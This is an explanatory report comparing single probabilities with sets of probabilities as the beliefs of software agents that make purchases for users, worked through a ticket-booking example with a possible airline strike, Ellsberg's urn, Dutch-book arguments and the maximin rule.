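# Sets of probabilities or a single probability as the beliefs of software agents that act for people

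## What does it mean for an agent to hold beliefs and act on them for someone?

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. When it acts for a person, say by booking a trip, it usually has to commit before it knows everything that affects the result. In the standard approach from decision theory, the study of how to choose well, the agent gives each relevant event one probability and picks the option that does best on average. Over about a century, philosophers, statisticians and economists have developed a rival approach, in which the agent can hold a set of probabilities for the same event when its information does not single one out. People still dispute which approach suits an agent that spends someone else's money.

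### Agents and their users

The usual definition of an agent comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. As *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) restates it, an agent is anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors. A program may perceive by fetching a web page and act by clicking a button. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority distinguishes agents from earlier consumer software by their ability to act. Search engines and chatbots inform a decision that the consumer then carries out, whereas an agent can carry it out for the consumer, even making the payment.

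OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, are a current example. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them on 2 December to those paying $20. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts the user has connected. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

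Purchases run through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that reached $20-a-month subscribers in the United States on the same day, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI commits to a security check for every purchase. The user sees the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. But OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or period that they set beforehand, according to a company forecast quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

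Even when a user must approve a purchase, the agent makes much of the decision. A user who approves a fare may never have seen the fares the agent passed over, or what it assumed about the chance of a cancellation. Once users approve purchases in advance, those assumptions will determine what the agent buys without anyone checking them.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or machine. In this report, "user" means the person the agent acts for, whose interests its choices should serve, because questions about belief and caution depend more on whose interests are at stake than on who made the request. That person usually makes the request too, but when an assistant asks an agent to book a trip for a manager, the manager is the user.

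### States, options and expected utility

A software agent needs a way to represent the decision it faces and a way to evaluate it (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2009, *Decision Making in Intelligent Agents*). The standard representation starts with *states*, which are the ways the relevant part of the world could turn out. States exclude one another and together cover every possibility the agent considers. An *event* is a collection of states. An *option* (decision theorists say "act") is something the agent can do, represented formally as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. *Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the user, taking into account price and everything else the user cares about, such as arriving on time.

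A *probability distribution* gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its utilities over the states, with each state weighted by its probability. In the notation of Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of the field, the expected utility of option $f$ under distribution $p$ is

$$EU_p(f) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

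where $s$ runs over the states, $f(s)$ is the outcome of the option in state $s$, and $u$ is the utility function. An agent whose beliefs are one distribution, and which always takes an option with the highest expected utility, is a *single-probability agent*.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem about people whose preferences among acts satisfy certain postulates. As *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) summarises it, such a person chooses as if they had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and maximised expected utility. A program can have beliefs in this sense without storing a probability anywhere, and calling them beliefs implies nothing about an inner life. If a program does compute its probabilities explicitly, its designer can decide what form the beliefs take.

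### Four tickets and a possible strike

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a journey for a fixed day. Airline staff may strike on that day, and the agent must buy now. It has found three air fares and a train. Basic is the cheapest fare and worthless in a strike. Saver costs slightly more and returns a little of its value if the flight does not leave. Flexible costs more again and lets the user recover a fair part of the loss. The train is slow and runs regardless. There are two states, and the user's utilities are these:

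| Ticket | No strike | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | 0 |
| Saver | 92 | 17 |
| Flexible | 85 | 40 |
| Train | 65 | 65 |

The scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome on the list to 100 for the best. A score of 65 for the train means that the user would find the train exactly as good as a gamble with a 65 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 35 per cent chance of the worst. This interpretation comes from the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in the 1940s. The scores therefore already include any dislike of gambling the user has, and an agent that knows the probabilities has no reason to add caution of its own. The example also assumes that the choice of ticket does not affect whether the staff strike.

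The agent has two equally credible forecasts of the strike. One puts the chance at 0.1 and the other at 0.5, and the agent cannot rule out any value in between.

A single-probability agent has to settle on one figure. The obvious one is the average of the forecasts, 0.3, which makes the chance of no strike 0.7. The calculation is then short:

- Basic: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70
- Saver: 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 17 = 69.5
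- Flexible: 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 40 = 71.5
- Train: 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 65 = 65

The agent buys Flexible, which scores 1.5 points higher than Basic. A second agent might have long, reliable records of comparable days, with strikes on three in ten of them. It would also use 0.3, do the same calculation and buy the same ticket. But the second agent knows the chance of a strike about as well as anyone can, while the first has taken the midpoint between forecasts that differ by a factor of five.

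### Risk, ambiguity and the credal set

Decision theorists say that the agent with the records faces *risk* and the agent with the forecasts faces *ambiguity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) defines risk as cases where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, and ambiguity as cases where the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Hill follows the economists in using "uncertainty" for cases where nobody supplies the probabilities, and many writers say "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, who drew a similar distinction in 1921. Ambiguity also comes in degrees. The booking agent, for example, knows that a strike is no more likely than not and that the danger is too large to ignore.

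To represent a position like that, the alternative design replaces the single distribution with a *credal set*, the set of probability distributions that represents the agent's beliefs. The booking example has only two states, so the probability of a strike determines the whole distribution. The credal set contains every distribution that gives the strike a probability from 0.1 to 0.5. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest probabilities that the distributions in the set give it. These are 0.1 and 0.5 for the strike and, by subtraction from 1, 0.5 and 0.9 for "no strike".

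The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the agent's beliefs to those of a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion. The comparison works only if the members have no voting weights. Halpern makes the equivalent point about a coin that has one of two possible biases. If each bias is given a probability, a single distribution over the tosses captures all the uncertainty. Weighting the two strike forecasts would have the same effect, and equal weights would return the agent to 0.3. Much of the disagreement between the designs is about what an agent may do when the forecasts are "equally credible". A defender of the single probability takes equal credibility as a reason to weight the forecasts equally. A defender of sets replies that having no reason to favour either forecast is different from having a reason to give each of them one half.

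The reply has a long history. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes argued that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* leaves open whether he would have accepted sets, since he thought of probability as a logical relation between propositions. Halpern lists the statistician Abraham Wald, in 1950, among those who considered judging an act by its lowest expected utility. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people make deliberate, consistent choices that do not maximise expected utility under any probabilities. From 1974 the philosopher Isaac Levi, who used the name "credal set", argued that refusing to name an exact probability can rest on "a very clear and cool judgement" about weak evidence. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler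 supplied postulates like Savage's for choice by lowest expected utility. Two years later Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave the subject its fullest treatment up to then and did much to establish the name "imprecise probability". Danielson and Ekenberg later applied the same concern to software. They argued that designers cannot know an agent's environment precisely when they build the agent, so its decision methods should be able to handle uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

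### What the set gives the booking agent

With a credal set, an option no longer has one expected utility. It has one for each distribution in the set. The smallest of these is the option's *lower expectation* and the largest its *upper expectation*. (In sets that lack their own end points, the definition uses the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound.) For the four tickets, the calculation at the two forecasts gives:

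| Ticket | Strike chance 0.1 | Strike chance 0.5 | Lower to upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 90 | 50 | 50 to 90 |
| Saver | 84.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 to 84.5 |
| Flexible | 80.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 to 80.5 |
| Train | 65 | 65 | exactly 65 |

Two calculations per ticket are enough, although the set contains infinitely many distributions. Expected utility changes linearly with the chance of a strike. Basic, for instance, loses one point for every extra percentage point of strike risk. The smallest and largest values are therefore at the ends of the interval. Halpern states more generally that adding weighted averages of distributions already in a set does not change any lower or upper expectation. An agent that considered only the two forecasts would get the same four intervals.

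The width of a ticket's interval shows how much its value depends on the unknown chance of a strike. Basic's interval spans 40 points and Flexible's spans 18. The train's has no width because a strike would not affect its value. A single-probability agent records only 70 for Basic and 65 for the train, with no indication that the figure for Basic is less certain.

Comparing the intervals side by side can mislead, however, because they all depend on the same unknown. The table includes 90 for Basic and 62.5 for Flexible, but no distribution in the set gives both values. If the chance of a strike is 0.1, Basic is worth 90 and Flexible is worth 80.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns more generally that lower and upper values summarise a set of probabilities and leave out some of its information. An agent that kept only the four intervals and discarded the set could no longer tell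 which values go together.

Keeping the whole set does not identify a best ticket either. At a strike chance of 0.1 the tickets rank Basic, Saver, Flexible, Train. At 0.5 the order is reversed, so no ticket ranks above another at every probability in the set. Declining to choose leaves the user without a ticket, which is also a choice, and possibly a bad one. To buy anything, the agent needs a further rule for choosing a ticket given the set, and the rules that theorists have proposed do not all lead to the same ticket.

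## What can a set of probabilities express that one probability cannot?

An agent with a credal set needs an extra rule for making choices that an agent with a single probability does not. The extra rule is worthwhile only if the set contains something useful that a single distribution leaves out. Supporters of sets have several arguments that it does, and defenders of the single probability have an answer to each.

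Most of the arguments rely on the same interpretation of a set. Anna Mahtani (2019), in a handbook chapter also called *Imprecise Probabilities*, explains that whatever holds for every distribution in the set holds for the agent's beliefs. The booking agent therefore believes that a strike is no more likely than not, because every distribution in its set gives the strike a probability of at most 0.5. But some distributions make a strike more likely than drawing a heart from a shuffled pack, which has a chance of 0.25, and others make it less likely. The agent therefore has no view on which is more likely, whereas an agent with a single probability always has one.

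### How much evidence there is

Suppose someone has tossed one coin a hundred times and seen fifty heads. Nobody has tossed a second coin, and the agent knows nothing about its bias. The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the *balance* of evidence, meaning how far it favours one hypothesis over another, from its *weight*, meaning how much of it there is. (Keynes wrote of the "weight of argument". Lawyers who speak of the weight of evidence usually mean the balance, as Peden (2018) points out.)

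In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument for sets, the evidence about the two coins has the same balance but very different weight. If beliefs ought to reflect weight, the agent should not have the same belief about both coins, but an agent with a single probability gives heads 0.5 for each. An agent with a credal set can use a narrow range around 0.5 for the tested coin, or exactly 0.5 if it also knows the coin is fair, and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

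Halpern adds an objection from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. If an agent assigns heads a probability of 0.5 and treats the tosses as independent, it must assign a probability above 0.999 to getting between 498,000 and 502,000 heads in a million tosses. An agent that has never seen the coin tossed should not be that confident.

Defenders of the single probability reply that the difference shows up in how much new data changes the agent's probability. Brian Skyrms calls a probability's stability under new data resiliency (many writers say *resilience*). If the agent starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, then after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses its probability of heads on the next toss is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, a formula that goes back to Laplace. For the untested coin this is 1/2, and a single head raises it to 2/3. For the tested coin it is 51/102, also 1/2, but another head raises it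 only to 52/103, or about 0.505. The same starting assumption also gives them an answer to Kyburg. An agent that is unsure of the bias does not treat the tosses as independent, since each one is evidence about the next. It considers every possible number of heads in a million tosses equally likely, so it gives the range from 498,000 to 502,000 a probability of about 0.004.

The two agents that put the chance of a strike at 0.3 differ in the same way. Suppose both learn that staff went on strike on another comparable day. If the agent with records has data for 1,000 days, its probability rises to about 0.301. An agent that gave each forecast a weight of one half rises to 0.43, because a strike is five times as likely under one forecast as under the other.

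A single distribution can contain information about weight, provided it covers future observations as well as the event at hand. But resilience gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin, because both bets have the same expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theorist could invent a version of expected utility that penalises low resilience, but this would depart from the standard theory as much as credal sets do. The dispute is therefore about whether weight should affect a single choice when no further information is coming. Defenders of the single probability see no reason why it should, since nothing the agent learns later can change a bet it has already made.

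Sets are also a less reliable record of the weight of evidence than they seem. Peter Walley tentatively suggested measuring weight by the distance between the upper and lower probabilities. This distance is 0.4 for the strike, and it is always zero for an agent with a single probability. But the measure goes wrong when evidence conflicts. If the booking agent had seen only the lower forecast and trusted it, its set would have contained only 0.1. The second forecast gave it more evidence but widened the interval. It is more defensible to claim that sets can distinguish some cases that a single probability for the event cannot.

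Some supporters of sets hold only that an agent may use one, but Joyce holds that it sometimes must, because beliefs should be no sharper than the evidence requires. In Mahtani's account of his view, an agent that knows only that a chance lies in some interval should have a set that covers the interval. The booking agent would then be wrong to settle on 0.3. Joyce allows that extra evidence can make an exact figure acceptable. If someone picked a coin at random from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads had a partner equally biased towards tails, the agent could use 0.5, although the coin's own bias might be anywhere between, say, 0.2 and 0.8. Similarly, a record showing that each strike forecaster had been right half the time would support 0.3, but the booking agent has no such record.

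### Ellsberg's urn

Many people would rather bet on the tested coin, and Ellsberg built an example around preferences of this kind. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. (Ellsberg's urn had black balls instead of blue.) Someone will draw one ball at random. A person first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on blue, then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "blue or yellow". Each bet pays $100 if it wins and nothing if it loses. People commonly choose red the first time and "blue or yellow" the second time.

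Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the probabilities that any single distribution gives the three colours, and let $100 have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0. The expected utility of each bet is then just its probability of winning. Preferring red to blue requires

$$r > b.$$

Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires

$$b + y > r + y, \quad\text{and so}\quad b > r.$$

No distribution satisfies both conditions. The derivation does not use the number of red balls, so a mistake about that number cannot explain the choices. Neither can a dislike of gambling, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

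A credal set that matches the description of the urn gives red exactly 1/3, blue anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow whatever remains. The bets then have these expected utilities:

| Bet | Formula | Lower to upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $r$ | exactly 1/3 |
| Blue | $b$ | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $r + y$ | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | $b + y$ | exactly 2/3 |

An agent that compares lower expectations makes the common choices. It prefers red to blue, by 1/3 to 0, and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", by 2/3 to 1/3. The agent needs a cautious rule as well as the set to make these choices, because blue's expected utility may be above or below red's. The rule has to be cautious about probabilities because, as Ellsberg noted, a person who looked only at the worst payoffs would be indifferent, since every bet can pay nothing.

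The common choices in the urn example also rule out one modest interpretation of the credal set, that the person has an exact probability and merely cannot state it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Katie Steele with the observation that such a person would still choose according to some distribution in the set. No single distribution is consistent with both common choices.

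The argument depends less on how many people choose this way than on whether they are right to. Ellsberg explained to people that their choices conflicted with Savage's axioms, then let them change those choices. Some did, but others kept theirs, and Ellsberg reports that Savage himself was among these when last asked.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) offers a different explanation. Outside the laboratory, people who offer bets often know something about the odds or can influence them. A used-car buyer, for example, is wise to assume that the seller knows more about the car. So people develop a habit of avoiding bets that someone could rig against them, and they apply it even to an urn that nobody is rigging.

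Suspicion would produce the common choices because the contradiction depends on $b$ having the same value in both decisions. A person who suspects a trick expects no blue balls after betting on blue, and sixty after betting on "red or yellow". Each bet is then worth exactly its lower expectation. The person needs only one probability distribution for each possible bet, not a credal set. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this caution rational when an opponent can manipulate the odds and a mistake when nobody can. They also cite an experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy in which 84 per cent of subjects failed to combine known probabilities correctly in two-stage lotteries. This suggests that subjects in such experiments often make mistakes about probability even when every probability is known.

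The explanation is plausible, but it does not show that everyone who makes the common choices is confused, because someone could be certain that the urn is honest and still prefer red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to that person's preference by asking what it means not to know the "true" probability of something. They cite Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, who held that probabilities do not exist. The best meaning they can find for a "true" probability, which they take from the mathematician Émile Borel, is the probability that the best-informed people would agree on. Under that definition, caution is reasonable when a better-informed person might act against the agent's interests.

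The chance of a strike does not depend on which ticket a booking agent buys, so on this view the agent should use one probability for it. That reasoning does not apply to a seller who adjusts an offer after seeing what the agent wants. However, Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, treats a credal set as the set of distributions that would be reasonable to start from, given poor evidence. This definition does not require a hidden true probability or an opponent.

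### Forecasters who disagree

An agent that receives conflicting forecasts can average them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which averaging destroys something the forecasters agree on. Let $X$ be a delay on an outward journey and $Y$ a delay on the return. One forecaster gives each a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Both hold that the delays are independent, meaning that a delay on one journey is no evidence about the other. The forecasters' probabilities for two delays are therefore 1/9 and 4/9. The average is

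$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac19 + \tfrac49\right) = \tfrac{5}{18}.$$

The averaged probability of each delay is 1/2, so the probability of both would be 1/4 if the delays were independent. The averaged probability of both is 5/18, which is larger, so an agent that adopts the average believes that delays tend to occur together, which neither forecaster believes. It would pay more for insurance that pays only if both journeys run late than it would if it kept the same probability for each delay but treated the delays as independent, as both forecasters do. In a set that contains just the two forecasts, the delays are independent under each forecast.

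The best reply is that the average is correct. Suppose the agent thinks each forecaster equally likely to be right. A delay on the outward journey is evidence for the pessimist, whose weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the probability of a delay on the return rises from 1/2 to 5/9. The forecasters see no connection between the delays because each is confident of one figure, but the agent is unsure which figure is right. If the agent has grounds for its weights, it seems right to treat the delays as connected, and the example gives no reason to prefer a set. If it has no grounds for them, the connection comes entirely from weights it made up.

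Levi required a credal set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. A convex set that contains the two forecasts also contains their average, under which the delays are not independent. The set therefore can't represent the forecasters' agreement that the delays are independent. The agent may not notice this loss in a single purchase, because adding the averages doesn't change the lower and upper expectations.

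The example has a relative in which nobody disagrees. Suppose the agent knows that the chance of a delay is 0.2 on the outward journey and 0.3 on the return, but has no idea how the delays are related. The laws of probability then imply only that

$$\max\{0,\ p(X)+p(Y)-1\} \le p(X \text{ and } Y) \le \min\{p(X),\ p(Y)\},$$

which puts the chance of two delays between 0 and 0.2. An agent that assumes independence gets 0.06. It has turned ignorance about a connection into a belief that there is none. A single-probability agent can make a more careful assumption, but it has to make one. A set can leave the question open.

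When members of a group differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no compromise made up of one probability and one utility function, other than a member's own pair, can respect every preference they share. This would be a problem for an agent that books for a couple with different tastes. It does not arise for the booking agent, which serves one user with one utility function. If both forecasts favour one ticket over another under that function, every weighted average of the forecasts does too.

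### When no available hypothesis is true

In Bayesian learning, an agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Many of the guarantees for this kind of learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a condition called *realisability*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent in the real world cannot expect to meet this condition. The world contains the agent itself, along with people and programs at least as complicated, so no collection of hypotheses that a computer can work with will include a complete description of it.

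Suppose an agent that forecasts strikes has only two hypotheses, that the chance of a strike is 0.1 on every comparable day or that it is 0.5, and gives them equal weight. The true chance is 0.3. After 100 days with 30 strikes, Bayes' rule gives odds of more than 1,200 to 1 for 0.5 over 0.1. The agent has good data but is almost certain of a false hypothesis, because the alternative fits the data even worse.

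Infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Aryal and colleagues build on, comes from AI safety research. It lets an agent either average hypotheses with weights, as a Bayesian does, or keep them together without weights and judge each action by the hypothesis least favourable to it. (These hypotheses are more elaborate than credal sets because they also include a term that helps the agent keep its plans consistent as it learns.) Its appeal is that a hypothesis can be incomplete and still be true. For example, "The chance of a strike is between 0.1 and 0.5 each day, in whatever pattern" may be true even if the pattern depends on pay talks that the agent could never model.

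In the example, a single-probability agent can easily fix the problem by adding more hypotheses. If it allowed every chance from 0 to 1, it would soon settle near 0.3. It could also reserve some probability for "none of these" and watch for forecasts that keep failing. These precautions cover many ordinary cases, but they work less well when the missing hypothesis is about how other people respond to the agent, as when a seller learns how the agent reacts to strike warnings and sets prices accordingly.

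An agent that uses a set of probabilities can still be wrong, because the true probability may lie outside the set. If the true chance of a strike were 0.8, Flexible would be worth 49, which is less than the lower expectation of 62.5 that the booking agent calculated. The agent needs the truth to lie somewhere in the set, which is a weaker requirement than having it among a list of exact hypotheses. A wider set weakens the requirement further, but a very wide set supports few conclusions.

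### A probability for each probability

A more general answer to all four arguments is that a single-probability agent that is unsure of the chance of a strike can treat that chance as another unknown quantity and assign probabilities to its possible values. These *second-order probabilities* can reflect how much evidence the agent has and how much its sources disagree, and the agent can revise them by Bayes' rule.

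In a single choice, however, only the average of the second-order probability matters. If the chance of a strike is $q$, Basic is worth $100 - 100q$. Averaging over the possible values of $q$ gives $100 - 100\bar q$, where $\bar q$ is their mean, and the same reasoning applies to the other tickets. An agent that spreads its second-order probability evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore chooses exactly as if it knew the chance to be 0.3. For the same reason, no second-order probability over the contents of Ellsberg's urn can produce the common choices. The spread matters when several uncertain events are connected. Suppose the user has trips on two days with the same unknown chance of a strike. An agent that gives each forecast a weight of one half puts the probability of strikes on both days at 0.13, while one that is sure the chance is 0.3 and treats the days as independent puts it at 0.09.

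Some decision rules, such as the smooth ambiguity rule, use the second-order probability in a way other than averaging. An agent that follows such a rule is not a single-probability agent in the standard sense.

A further problem is where the second-order probability comes from. An agent with no reason to favour any value between 0.1 and 0.5 might treat them all as equally likely. It could just as well express the same information as odds. The odds on a strike are the chance of a strike divided by the chance of no strike, and they run from 1/9 to 1. Treating all of these as equally likely gives a mean chance of

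$$\frac98\int_{1/9}^{1}\frac{t}{1+t}\,dt = 1 - \frac98\ln\frac95 \approx 0.34.$$

Bookmakers often quote the odds against an event instead. For the strike, these odds lie between 1 and 9, and treating every value in that range as equally likely gives a mean chance of $\tfrac18\ln 5$, or about 0.20.

| What the agent treats as evenly spread | Mean chance of a strike | Basic | Flexible | Ticket bought |
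|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strike | 0.30 | 70 | 71.5 | Flexible |
| Odds on a strike | 0.34 | 66.1 | 69.8 | Flexible |
| Odds against a strike | 0.20 | 79.9 | 75.9 | Basic |

If an agent spreads its belief evenly over the odds on a strike instead of over the chance of one, it gets a different probability but chooses the same ticket. If it spreads its belief evenly over the odds against a strike, it chooses a different ticket, although it has learned nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in climate science, where researchers may be equally ignorant of how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls out. The two quantities are inversely related, so an even spread over one is an uneven spread over the other. A credal set avoids the problem, since "a chance between 0.1 and 0.5" and "odds against of between 1 and 9" describe the same set.

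The philosopher Jon Williamson, who defends single probabilities, accepts that the answer depends on the language the agent uses to describe its problem, but argues that the choice of language reflects part of the agent's evidence. This argument is somewhat convincing for the strike, because the forecasters gave chances and nobody mentioned odds. It is less convincing in Adam Elga's example, where a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see which description of the bag's contents would give the right probability that toothpaste comes next.

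Williamson also asks supporters of sets a good question, which is how an agent that cannot justify exactly 0.3 can justify a set that stops at exactly 0.1 and 0.5. The agent might need a set of sets, and then a set of those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a pragmatic answer, that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. This is reasonable for software, but it means that supporters of sets cannot object to every arbitrary number and must argue instead that arbitrary end points do less harm than an arbitrary figure between them. That argument seems right in the booking example, because the end points come from actual forecasts.

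### Savage's axioms

Defenders of a single probability can also argue directly that any rational agent must have one. Savage's theorem is one such argument, and sets of probabilities conflict with two of its postulates.

Savage's first postulate requires a complete ordering of acts. Given any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. His second postulate, the *sure-thing principle*, requires the agent to ignore any state in which both acts have the same payoff. Ellsberg's urn tests this principle directly. A yellow ball pays nothing whether the bet is on red or on blue, and it pays $100 whether the bet is on "red or yellow" or on "blue or yellow". The two choices are otherwise identical, so under the principle someone who prefers red to blue should also prefer "red or yellow" to "blue or yellow".

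Supporters of sets can give up either postulate. An agent that ranks acts by their lower expectations has a complete ordering but violates the sure-thing principle. Nehring prefers to give up completeness, as Walley and the economist Truman Bewley did. On their view, the agent prefers one ticket to another only when that ticket has the higher expectation under every distribution in its set. The booking agent then has no preference between Basic and Flexible, since Basic is better by 9.5 points at a strike chance of 0.1 and worse by 12.5 at 0.5.

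The agent will buy one of the tickets, but its purchase need not reveal a preference. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent, or judging two things equally good, from being undecided, or having made no judgement. The difference can show up in behaviour. Suppose the airline improves Basic so that it is worth one point more in each state. An agent that put the strike chance at exactly 3/11 would have been indifferent between Basic and Flexible, and would now prefer Basic. The agent with the credal set is still undecided, because the two forecasts still disagree about which ticket is better. Kaplan also argues that completeness is sometimes the wrong ideal. An agent that forces itself to rank everything ends up with exact probabilities that its evidence does not support.

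But the agent has to act, and Nehring asks why it should not fill the gaps in its preferences arbitrarily when the time comes. He answers with a variation on Pascal's wager. There are many possible gods, each demanding exclusive devotion, and the evidence for each is the same. A secular life has utility −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. Devotion to a particular god has utility 9 if that god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does. An agent that gave some god a probability of more than 5 per cent would prefer worshipping that god to a secular life. Since nothing distinguishes the gods, choosing one this way amounts to choosing at random. With more than twenty gods, a random choice has a lower expected utility than a secular life, whether one of the gods exists or none does.

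So an agent that chooses a probability arbitrarily can end up acting on a hope that it has no more reason to hold than many others. The example is less worrying for an agent that takes the midpoint of two forecasts, because the midpoint favours neither of them. It does count against picking whichever probability justifies an attractive option.

### Dutch books and one-sided prices

The other direct argument for single probabilities, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and de Finetti, is that an agent can avoid a *Dutch book* only if its betting prices follow the rules of probability. A Dutch book is a collection of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them.

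Suppose one contract pays 100 if there is a strike and another pays 100 if there is not. The agent must name one price for each contract, at which it is willing to buy or sell. If it names 30 and 60, a trader can buy both contracts from it for 90. One of them is certain to pay 100, so the agent loses 10. If it names 30 and 80, the trader can sell it both contracts for 110, and the agent again loses 10. Only prices that add up to 100 are safe, and dividing those by 100 gives a probability for each event.

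Halpern points to the assumption that does the work, which is that the agent will take either side of a bet at the same price. Traders in financial markets do not generally do this. They quote one price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell. An agent with a credal set can use its lower and upper probabilities in the same way:

| Contract | Agent buys at or below | Agent sells at or above |
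|---|---|---|
| Pays 100 if there is a strike | 10 | 50 |
| Pays 100 if there is no strike | 50 | 90 |

A trader who buys both contracts from this agent pays at least 140 for a certain 100. A trader who sells it both receives at most 60 and owes 100. No other combination of trades guarantees the agent a loss either, because every trade it accepts has an expected gain of zero or more under every distribution in its set, and so their total does too. That would be impossible if the agent lost in both states. The argument establishes that an agent's prices must fit together, which they can do as a single probability or as lower and upper probabilities that come from a set.

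The agent neither buys nor sells the strike contract at prices between 10 and 50. An agent with a single probability has no such gap, because it will take at least one side of any bet. Supporters of sets regard the gap as a natural way to suspend judgement. Williamson objects that the gap makes prices a poor guide to belief, because an agent could demand very favourable terms out of caution and reveal little about what it thinks. Kaplan replies that a price is also a poor guide to belief if the agent names it only because someone insisted.

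The gap can cost the user money even though it never exposes the agent to a sure loss. An agent that considers two bets separately may turn down both, even when taking both would guarantee a profit. Elga uses such a pair of bets to argue that an agent's probabilities should be exact.

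## How does the maximin rule choose, and what justifies it?

The common choices in Ellsberg's urn follow from a credal set combined with a cautious rule, *maximin*. An agent that uses maximin works out the lower expectation of each option and takes the option whose lower expectation is highest. If $C$ is the credal set, the agent looks for the option that achieves

$$\max_{f}\ \min_{p\in C}\ EU_p(f).$$

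The lower expectations of the four tickets are 50 for Basic, 54.5 for Saver, 62.5 for Flexible and 65 for the train, so a maximin agent buys the train ticket. The single-probability agent that settled on 0.3 bought Flexible and ranked the train last.

Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility, and statisticians call it Gamma-maximin, after the letter they use for the set. Statisticians often count losses instead of utilities, and then call the rule "minimax" because the agent minimises its largest expected loss. The rule is less cautious than judging an option by its worst outcome. For example, Flexible scores only 40 in a strike, but its lower expectation is 62.5 because every distribution in the set gives at least an even chance of no strike.

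### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

A designer could choose maximin because it seems prudent, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem offers a more systematic argument by identifying exactly which preferences amount to following the rule. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), the working paper that preceded the 1989 article, starts from another of Ellsberg's examples. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A holds fifty of each colour, and nobody knows the proportions in urn B. People commonly prefer to bet on urn A, whichever colour wins. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this preference by supposing that people have a set of priors (starting probability distributions) and dislike uncertainty. The same explanation accounts for the common choices in the three-colour urn.

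Several of the theorem's axioms concern *mixtures*. A half-and-half mixture of two options works like a fair coin toss between them, so its utility in each state is the average of their utilities in that state. A *constant* option, such as the train, is equally good in every state. The six axioms, which Gilboa and Schmeidler kept in the published article, are these:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
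| Weak order | The agent can rank any two options, and its rankings are transitive. |
| Certainty independence | Mixing two options with the same constant option, in the same proportion, never changes their order. |
| Continuity | If $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and some other mixture of them is worse. |
| Monotonicity | An option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. |
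| Uncertainty aversion | If two options are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. |
| Non-degeneracy | The agent prefers something to something else. |

An agent's preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if the agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions. The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. The sixth axiom makes the set unique as well.

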